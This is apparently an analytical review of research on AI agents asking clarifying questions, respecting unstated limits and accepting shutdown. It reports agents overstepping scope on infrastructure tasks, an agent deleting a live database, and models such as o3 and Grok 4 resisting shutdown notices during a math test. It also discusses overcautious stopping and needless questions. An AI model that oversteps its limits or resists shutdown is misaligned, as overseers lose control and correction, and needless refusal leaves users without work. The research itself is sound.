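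Researchers should report how often an assistant asks questions separately for underspecified and clear requests. The overall rate could be the same with people as with simulated users even if the assistant's questions no longer depended on what was missing from the request. Asking people less often could be correct if they answer less reliably than simulated users or find questions more of a burden.

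The assistant that Berant and colleagues trained would be a good candidate for this test, because researchers could raise the stated penalty for a question and see whether the assistant still asks less often when its partner is a person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the ask rate from 50% to 30% at the 5% significance level, they would need about 93 conversations with each partner. Suh and colleagues recruited about that many people for each pair of assistants.

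## Whether agents ask during long tasks

A chat model that misreads a question usually wastes one reply. An agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, can do a lot of work on the wrong task before anyone notices. This changes the value of asking. Suppose an agent is 70% sure which of two reports a user wants, each report takes 20 steps to write, and a question burdens the user as much as three wasted steps would.

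- If the agent guesses and the user checks only the finished report, it wastes 0.3 × 20 = 6 steps on average.
- If it asks before it starts writing, the burden is 3.
- If it asks after 10 steps of writing, the burden is 0.3 × 10 + 3 = 6, so it might as well have guessed.

With a five-step report, guessing would waste only 1.5 steps on average, and the agent should not ask at all.

Asking immediately is not always best either. Suppose the agent must read some files before it writes anything, and there is a 50% chance that they reveal which report the user wants. If it reads them first and asks only when they don't help, the average burden falls to 1.5. Assistance games therefore predict that an agent will look for information first and then, if it is still unsure, ask before it commits itself, like the kitchen assistant that made the dough before asking about the filling.

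### Taking information out of a task

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested agents on three sets of tasks after removing part of the instructions. MCP-Atlas contains fairly short tasks that require several online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to real computer code. The researchers prepared each task in four stages:

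1. A language model divides the instructions into pieces. It rates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. It rewrites the instructions without one or two of the pieces.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times.
4. The researchers call the missing information critical if the agents always fail without it, benign if they always succeed, and divergent if the results vary. They discard versions in which the deletion has merely created a different task that the agents complete correctly.

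In one office task, the full instructions tell the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version still names both files and the spreadsheet to create, but does not say what to calculate.

This process produced 285 shortened tasks. Agents attempted them with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, who had the full instructions and supplied only the missing information. The prompt told agents that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, that critical information might be missing, and that they should use the tool to ask for it. The ask rates therefore show how often agents ask when told to, which may differ a lot from how often they ask by default.

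The table gives MCP-Atlas results for four of the five models. A model succeeds at a task if at least one of its three runs succeeds.

| Model | Success with full instructions | Information removed, no asking | Information removed, asking possible | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
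| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Most of the benefit came from tasks that lacked critical information, where Opus rose from 14% to 70%. The drop from the first column to the second is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose only tasks that Opus, GPT-5.2 and a third model had completed at least once. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the models would have scored less than 100% on a second attempt even with no information missing.

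The results were less encouraging on the other two sets of tasks. On the office tasks, being able to ask raised the success rate by only 4 to 7 percentage points, from about 32%. On code repairs, Sonnet asked 11% of the time and did no better, while GPT-5.2 asked 81% of the time and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

GPT-5.2's gain on code may also be inflated. Without the tool, it failed every repair that lacked critical information and completed all the others. This could happen if the researchers had sorted the tasks using GPT-5.2's own runs. In that case, the model would have done better on a second attempt at the repairs it had failed, even without asking. The other three models tested on code completed 26% to 45% of those repairs without asking.

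The published ask rates may also be too high. Pu and colleagues define the ask rate as the share of runs in which the model asked a question, and they report 73% for Sonnet on MCP-Atlas. But they also report that Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs, with an average of 1.11 in the runs where it asked any, which implies that it asked in about 56% of runs. The 73% might be the share of tasks on which Sonnet asked at least once in three attempts.

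Pu and colleagues also tested whether asking varied with the burden on the user. They told Sonnet that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, working on something else but available, or a busy executive. Sonnet asked 266, 241 and 124 questions respectively. Its score for partial progress was 26, 24 and 17 points higher than when it couldn't ask, so the questions it dropped for the executive were less useful on average than the ones it kept. How much Sonnet needed the missing information also mattered. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the information was critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when the information was benign and the user was busy.

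The theory predicts this pattern, but the prompts did more than describe the user. The first told Sonnet not to guess, and the last told it to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, so Sonnet may simply have followed those instructions. The numerical penalty that Berant and colleagues used isolated the burden of asking better.

Making an agent plan first can weaken the link between whether it asks and whether it needs to. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 with its standard prompt asked in 74% of runs when critical information was missing and in 58% when the missing information was benign. With a prompt that made it write a plan first, it asked in 77% and 88%, respectively. Planning may have led it to notice unspecified details that didn't matter, though there were only 15 benign tasks.

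### How quickly an answer loses its value

An agent that asks may still ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They started from a simple model in which C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, an answer at time t is worth at most 1 − C(t) times what it would have been worth at the start. They expected answers about the goal to lose value quickly, because almost everything an agent does depends on it. They expected answers about inputs, such as which file to use, to lose value more slowly, because fewer actions depend on an input and the agent can often find it by searching.

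To test this, they took 84 of the shortened tasks from Pu and colleagues and removed the tool for asking. They then sent the missing information, such as a request for the result in CSV format, in a message after the model had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it usually needed with full instructions.

The next table shows the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three runs, where a case is one model attempting one task.

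| Tasks and missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repairs, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repairs, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Office tasks, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

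On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal had to arrive almost at once to be useful. These tasks take between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. In one task, the user wants data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents that were told nothing more produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When a message asking for CSV arrived halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it arrived at the 90% point, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

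The samples are small, though. The first row covers 18 cases, so the fall from 78% to 50% is five cases. After a correction for testing several time points, an answer was significantly better than none only when it came within the first 30% of the run, and only for goals and constraints that were critical to success.

Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that an answer after the middle of a run leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but their results for code repairs contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a run succeeded in 71% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This is probably because agents can rewrite their earlier code, much as players in the Minecraft game could break a wrong block and lose little. Some of the code repairs also took only one action, and in those runs all five messages arrived at the same moment.

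### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues then gave the tool back and counted how often three models used it in 300 sessions on seven of the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet halfway through.

Pu and colleagues had reported much higher rates for these models on office tasks (87%, 79% and 32%) with the same prompt wording. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and the earlier rates may count tasks instead of runs. The models rank in the same order in both studies, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

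Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. This is less certain than it sounds, because the evidence that agents must ask early comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the evidence about when models ask comes from the office tasks. On the office tasks, learning the goal made no clear difference at any point, and agents often failed even with full instructions. By the halfway point, only about 14% of the agents' actions were ones that a fully informed agent would not have taken, and some of those may have been useful exploration. An agent that spends the first half of a session reading files and then asks could be acting optimally under the theory.

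GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Sonnet but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not show that GPT-5.2's questions were worse.

### Asking for something the user can supply

A good question must be about something that affects the result and that the user knows. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both conditions in *Asking What Matters*, using software bug reports. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports to leave out some kinds of information, then had a coding agent try to fix the bugs. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, the agent succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the originals.

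To find out which kinds of information mattered most, they trained a statistical model to predict success from what each report contained. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each kind of information changes the prediction on average. Details of the error, such as the message the program printed, had the highest value (0.18). Among the common kinds, guidance on how to make the repair came next (0.10), followed by a description of the correct behavior (0.06).

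The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often omit is not the most valuable, but their table and text disagree about what people omit. In the table, 65% of unclear reports lack details of the error and 33% lack a description of the correct behavior, while the text reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often omit the most valuable information.

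The researchers then compared questions that a user could probably answer with questions that she could not. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. This is only an approximation, because a real user may know more or less than she wrote in her report. Answerable questions tended to concern things a user can see, such as which URL appears in an error message. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state, such as which part of its error handling had failed.

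They used these findings to design rewards for a small, eight-billion-parameter model that asks questions before the coding agent starts work. The agent repaired about 37% of the faults with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. This supports the theory's claim that many questions are not worth their burden. However, both models had to ask questions, so the experiment does not show whether either would recognize a report that needed none.

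### Newer models with a client to question

*SWE-Clar*, a benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 100 software projects. The projects are based on jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client for as many rounds as it likes, then has to write the software without further help. The instructions require it to ask about important details, so the benchmark measures how well agents ask, not whether they would ask unprompted.

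For two of the models, Li and colleagues varied what the agent could learn from the client.

| Model | Projects completed with no client | After questioning the client | With all requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between having no client and having the full requirements for one model, and about 52% for the other. Part of the benefit comes from learning details that the tests depend on, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. Sensible software can fail if the agent guesses these details wrongly. After questioning the client, GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the projects, the most of the nine models. It may have had a small advantage, because Li and colleagues also used it to identify the requirements and help write the tests.

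Agents did not always understand the answers they received. In a separate run, Li and colleagues quizzed each agent about the client's requirements. Of the requirements that the client had fully explained during questioning, agents got 2.8% to 6.4% wrong, depending on the model. Their software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the quiz answer about it was correct, compared with 34% to 68% when the answer was wrong.

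The original conversations between clients and freelancers give some support for asking early. In conversations where new requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. Almost a third came later. An agent that can ask only at the beginning can't ask questions that arise from the work.

### The same model in different software

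A language model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to work as an agent. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and keeps the run going. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the harness affects asking. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses on the same 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the limits on the agent's actions were either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every pairing of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

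Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with the other three harnesses, averaged over the five models and the six incomplete versions. The rate varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than between models (3.9 points), largely because of NullClaw.

The same model can therefore ask much more or less often on the same tasks, depending on the harness. A harness might reduce asking by making the model more confident, by telling it to finish alone, or by hiding that somebody could answer. Asking less would be correct in the last case, but the comparison does not show which explanation applies. Differences between harnesses may help explain why Sonnet asked so much less on code repairs than on other tasks in the study by Pu and colleagues, who used a different harness for each set of tasks.

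Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies to the agents' questions would have helped, without sending any. They replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the user would supply everything that was missing and that the agent would use it well.

| Version of the task | Success observed | Success if requests got full answers |
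|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |

Agents appear to notice a missing goal more readily than an ambiguous one. Suppose that every run in which the agent asked failed, and that full answers would have made 76.5% of them succeed. The estimated gains then imply that agents asked in roughly 32% of runs with a missing goal and 9% of those with an ambiguous one. Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at 30% of office tasks when they deleted a detail and 19% when they replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". They suggest that a gap is easier to notice, while vague wording encourages confident guesses.

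This matters for the theory because two readings of an ambiguous goal can differ as much as two guesses about a missing one. An agent that asks only when it notices that information is missing will miss many cases where a question would be valuable. Agents also rarely asked when the limits on their actions were unclear, and many guessed and overstepped them.

### Claude Code in everyday use

All these experiments used prepared tasks, and any answers came from simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The study compares how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it, across about 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on tasks of minimal complexity. People also interrupted it more often as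 tasks became more complex, but its requests increased faster, and it asked more often than people interrupted.

To find out why work stopped, Anthropic had Claude sort samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table lists the common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
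| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The first and third reasons on the left, which together account for 48% of the stops, are information-seeking in the sense of an assistance game, because the answer reveals something about what the user wants. Requests for approval, at 11%, are closer to deference. A missing password prevents the agent from working even if it knows what the user wants.

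When people interrupt to supply missing context, the agent may in some cases have needed to ask for it, but in others it may have had no way to know that anything was missing. These interruptions matter more when people do not check each action in advance. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

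Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty. An agent that asks at a fixed rate could produce the same pattern if complex tasks give it more opportunities to ask. For example, an agent that asked at random in 2% of its steps would ask at least once in about 10% of five-step tasks and 22% of twelve-step tasks. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare equally long tasks that differ in how clear the request is.

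The data are also limited because they come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Claude also labeled how complex the work was and why it stopped, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the sessions by hand. If Claude tended to rate a session as more complex because it contained more questions, the labels would create some of the pattern. Anthropic adds that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts work, may affect how often it asks.

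Anthropic also did not measure whether each question was necessary. It acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A useful follow-up would record the agent's plan before each question and count how often the user's reply changed it.

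## Whether agents hold back when limits are left unstated

When the limits on their actions were unclear, agents in Huang and colleagues' tests rarely asked about them, and many overstepped them. An assistance game predicts more care, because an instruction that doesn't mention a limit leaves the agent unsure whether there is one. The agent should also be more careful when a wrong guess could do more damage, which researchers have now tested on coding agents. The idea behind such tests comes from earlier work on simulated robots.

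### An instruction as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its author wants. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't foresee that the robot will meet lava, so her reward function doesn't properly account for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

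Their robot instead asks what Alice could have meant, given the places she had in mind when she wrote the function:

1. It considers many reward functions that might be the true one.
2. For each, it works out V, the true reward that Alice's written function would earn in the environment she designed it for.
3. It assumes that the probability of her writing that function is proportional to e^(βV), where β measures how good she is at designing rewards.
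4. It combines this with its prior to get a probability for each possible true reward function.

Alice's environment had no lava, so V is the same whether she would love lava or hate it. Her function therefore leaves the robot as unsure about lava as it was before, even if the function happens to give lava a high score.

Uncertainty about the value of lava does not by itself make the robot careful. Suppose the short route crosses one square of lava, a detour lowers the reward by 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth +10, +2, −2 or −10.

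| Robot | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the average | Crosses the lava | 0 |
| Prepares for the worst case | Takes the detour | −1 |
| Asks Alice first | Crosses only if lava is worth +10 or +2 | 2.5, minus the burden of the question |

An assistance game predicts that the robot will ask if it can and if the burden of asking is below 2.5. If it can't learn anything more, it will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot that avoided lava without asking, so they added risk aversion by hand. Their robot samples possible reward functions and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward among them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little. A better prior could have a similar effect. If −10 were twice as likely as each of the other values, crossing would average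 −2, and a robot that maximized average reward would take the detour without any added risk aversion.

Preparing for the worst also requires deciding what counts as safe. If the designer gives one option a fixed reward of zero, the robot will choose it unless another option is better under every reward function in the sample. Fixing the value of the starting position makes a very unsure robot stay there. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the best reference point was the average mix of terrain in the training environment, probably because the test maps were so similar.

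They tested the method on grid maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot drove into lava less often than one that followed Alice's function literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to judge terrain from 50 raw measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward for the raw measurements that would explain behavior planned from the labels, and estimate how uncertain that reward was. They acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything its designer did not foresee would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the better remedy.

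### Infrastructure tasks with missing details

Coding agents meet their own kind of lava when they look after live computer systems. In 2026 an agent that was reportedly working on a test copy of the software of PocketOS, which serves car rental businesses, deleted the company's real database and its backups. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite this incident as a reason for their benchmark, UnderSpecBench. It contains 69 maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service or silencing an alert, and 32 versions of each instruction, for a total of 2,208. The versions differ in three ways:

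- **Intent:** how clearly the user states the action she wants, at four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely she identifies the thing to act on, at four levels.
- **Possible damage:** whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread and be impossible to undo.

One task is deleting stale branches, which are old lines of work in a code repository. The wordings here are invented to fit the levels.

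| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Fully specified | Delete the branch old-login from the test repository |
| Vague target | Delete the old branch from the test repository |
| Vague intent | The branch old-login is still there, and we release tonight |
| More possible damage | Delete the branch old-login from the repository all our teams use |

Suppose three branches could be "the old branch", and one of them belongs to a colleague. If the agent deletes only old-login, the run is a safe success. Deleting the colleague's branch counts as a wrong target. A command that deletes every old branch goes beyond the scope of the request, even though old-login was among them. The agent could also take no action, by asking which branch the user means, refusing, or merely listing what it would delete, which Ji and colleagues call deferring. (This is a narrower meaning than deference in an assistance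 game, since nobody has corrected the agent.)

A program checks the outcome by comparing the files, services and command logs before and after the run, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success. A language model sorts only the runs in which the agent took no action. In a blind check of 100 of these runs, a person agreed with 85 of the model's labels and found seven too unclear to judge.

The agents could act without approval for each step. Ji and colleagues tested three models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and two of them again in their developers' own harnesses. None of the three is among the strongest models available in late 2026.

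| Agent | Safe success | Wrong target or beyond scope | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

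All five agents overstepped more often than they succeeded safely. They crossed a boundary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The abstract's figure of 55.8% to 67.8% is a share of only the runs in which the agent acted.

The next table combines results from the five agents and compares the clearest and vaguest versions of the instructions. Each row averages over the other two kinds of variation, and the last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

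| Instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent fully stated | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent at its vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Less possible damage | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| More possible damage | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

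A vague target did the most harm. With an exact target, acting was better than doing nothing if an overstep was less than about 2.1 times as bad as a success was good (0.679 / 0.321). With the vaguest target, acting was better only if an overstep was less than a tenth as bad as a success was good. A careful agent should therefore have stopped almost every time, but the agents still acted in about 60% of those runs.

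The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, as the theory predicts. Vague intent had a less regular effect. Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs as the intent went from clear to vague. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when it can see three candidate branches, but nothing definite to ask about when it is given a vague wish.

### Whether agents took more care when more was at stake

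In theory, an agent should be less likely to act on a guess when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose it is 90% sure which branch the user wants deleted, and deleting the right one is worth 10. Acting is then worth 8 on average if a wrong deletion is worth −10, but −11 if a wrong deletion is worth −200.

The agents barely changed their behavior when more damage was possible. They acted in 64.0% of runs, compared with 65.5% when less damage was possible, and refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. DeepSeek-v4 contributed more runs than the others and hardly changed its behavior, which narrows the gap in the combined figures. When the five agents are weighted equally, the share of runs in which they acted falls from 58.0% to 55.9%. Claude Code acted slightly less (from 50.0% to 46.8%) and asked slightly more (from 42.0% to 47.1%). These changes are in the predicted direction but far too small given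 the difference between a contained mistake and an irreversible one.

The test itself may partly explain this. Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of the instruction, not the files, tools or services, so an agent that inspected the system to judge the danger would have found no difference. The instructions with vaguer intent also hinted that the system was live, so some of the fall in action that the study attributes to vague intent could be a response to the apparent stakes. A cleaner test would vary how much damage an action could do in the environment, for example by removing the backups.

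However, the agents also acted most often on the kinds of task where caution would have been most useful. On infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, they went beyond scope in 77.2% of all runs and succeeded safely in 12.6%. No run can be both, so they acted in at least 89.8% of these runs, compared with about 65% overall. On deployment and traffic tasks, the same sum gives at least 76%. These are the two groups in which an action passes through shared systems, such as the rules that route all of a company's traffic, and can affect far more than its target. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes, but it is hard to reconcile with agents that weigh possible damage.

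### Looking for limits that the user does not know about

An agent that is unsure about a limit can sometimes find it without asking. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested whether agents do this. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and a user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the logs, most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

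Liu and colleagues distinguish the requirements a user states from the true requirements of the task. An agent is "outcome aligned" if its work meets all the true requirements when the user has stated only some of them. In a sample of 100 real conversations with coding agents, 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements later, and the researchers judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project itself.

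Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The first instruction covers at most two of these, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. Every missing requirement can be worked out from the code, the records or experiments that the agent can run. A task then goes as follows:

1. The agent explores the project, does the work and submits it.
2. A program checks the five requirements without telling the agent the result.
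3. If any requirement fails, the simulated user learns of one visible consequence, such as a customer who paid twice, and writes a new instruction.
4. The agent tries again, up to four submissions in all.

The agent can also ask the user, but she does not know the missing requirements, so the theory predicts that a good assistant will mostly look for them itself.

Liu and colleagues ran each of twelve models in three setups. In the first, they told the model to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing more. In the second, they told it to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate. The third used the second prompt with all the requirements written out. The table shows five of the eight models they class as frontier models. "Requirements met" is the average share of a task's five requirements that the work meets, and a task counts as completed only if the work meets all five.

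| Model | Requirements met, literal prompt | Requirements met, evidence prompt | Tasks completed, first try | Tasks completed, within four tries | Tasks completed, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 49% | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 69% | 22% | 59% | 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 48% | 69% | 28% | 63% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50% | 66% | 25% | 61% | 81% |
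| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | 58% | 11% | 31% | 78% |

When instructions were incomplete, the share of tasks the eight models completed on the first try fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. The share of requirements met, which counts partial success, fell by 23 to 43 points. The evidence prompt raised that share by 16 to 34 points over the literal prompt. But the literal prompt forbade inference, so we cannot tell from this comparison what the models would do with neither prompt.

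Later submissions recovered 30% to 71% of the loss in completed tasks. In the payment example, though, this kind of learning begins only after the agent's work has charged somebody twice. That may be acceptable when a refund can fix the mistake, but it would be a poor way to learn when the mistake destroys a database that has no backup.

After the first submission, the frontier models had fixed, by the next try, 37% to 59% of the problems that the user reported. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone complained about them. A common mistake was to repair the reported case but leave the underlying rule broken, for example by refunding one customer without preventing the next double charge.

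Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs. In 25 of them, the agent had made up its own rule in place of one that the project documented. In 21, the agent's own test had printed evidence of the violation, but the agent never fixed it. Another 24, mostly with small models, ended in breakdowns such as endless repetition. Agents were much worse at finding requirements in the research tasks, where breaking a limit on a budget or a measurement range produces no error message and the agent has to read about the limit in the records. When three models had to write a plan before starting work, none completed more tasks, and two scored 11 to 14 points lower on requirements met, often because they stopped exploring too early.

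The benchmark measures restraint only indirectly, because its score combines missing requirements that are limits, such as charging each order once, with features that the user forgot to mention. Its results are therefore stronger evidence about information-seeking than about caution. But they suggest that a coding agent may overstep an unstated limit because it never discovered the limit. If so, making the agent read the logs would help more than making it more risk-averse.

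### The price of stopping

An agent that stops at every doubt is useless, so developers have good reason to train against this behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope and sometimes continued without asking permission, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The same model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

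UnderSpecBench gives some idea of how many successes an agent loses by being cautious. In the same harness, DeepSeek-v4, which almost never stopped to ask, had a safe-success rate 17.0 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's and an overstep rate 18.4 points higher. DeepSeek-v4's approach was therefore better only if an overstep did less than about 0.9 times as much harm as a safe success did good, a ratio few people who run a live database would accept.

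Even this comparison favors the bolder model, DeepSeek-v4, too much, because Ji and colleagues end a run without credit when the agent asks a question. In practice, the user would answer and the agent would continue. Suppose every answer named the exact target, and the agent then succeeded safely 67.9% of the time, the average for runs with an exact target. Haiku's safe successes would rise from 20% to about 46%, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-v4. Its oversteps would also rise, from 28% to about 40%, but stay below DeepSeek-v4's 47%. On these assumptions, Haiku would finish more work with less damage, although the user would have to answer a question in almost four runs out of ten.

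Some of those questions were probably unnecessary. Haiku took no action in about 36% of the runs that named the target exactly, and vague intent probably justifies only some of these stops. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) suggests that developers can reduce unnecessary questions. It describes a multi-agent coding system that asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and succeeded about as often as agents that had full instructions.

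Requiring approval for every action is a cruder solution, and it can lead people to approve requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its permission requests. Nearly all the actions may have been good ones, or users may have stopped reading the requests, in which case the agent could learn very little from an approval about what they wanted. If an agent asks only when it is unsure and the damage could be serious, people have fewer requests to read and more reason to read each one.

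## Whether language models accept being shut down

People who no longer read an agent's permission requests can still order it to stop. Accepting that order is the clearest form of deference. The Minecraft study could not test this because the game had no off switch, but researchers have tested it with language models by announcing or requesting a shutdown partway through a task.

### A shutdown notice during a math test

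Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran the best-known experiment, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen leading models math problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the researchers warned each model in a message that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

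The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the user prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but its rate fell to 2% when they wrote that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad reads most of the results for the other models as evidence against widespread resistance.

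In the original version, the user had asked for answers, and nobody had asked the model to stop. There was only a notice that a command would trigger a shutdown. In the off-switch argument, a machine accepts a shutdown because the human's choice is evidence of what she wants, and this notice was very weak evidence. Suppose the remaining answers are worth 10 if the user still wants them, but continuing does harm worth 10 if she wants the model to stop. The model should then continue unless it thinks she probably wants it to stop. If the harm were worth 100, the model should stop once it put the probability that she wants it to stop above about 9%.

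The 88% to 95% figures don't clearly contradict the theory, because little was at stake in a math test. Grok 4's 72% is harder to reconcile with the theory, because by then the user had said what she wanted.

### Why a model might keep working

A model may resist shutdown because it learned in training to finish what it starts, even when someone interrupts. It may also be unsure whether the request for answers or the shutdown notice ranks higher, or it may be trying to preserve itself. For each explanation, the table shows how four changes to the experiment should affect resistance.

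| Change | Drive to finish | Unclear priorities | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that shutdown outranks the task | Continues if the drive is strong | Ends | Continues if the motive is strong |
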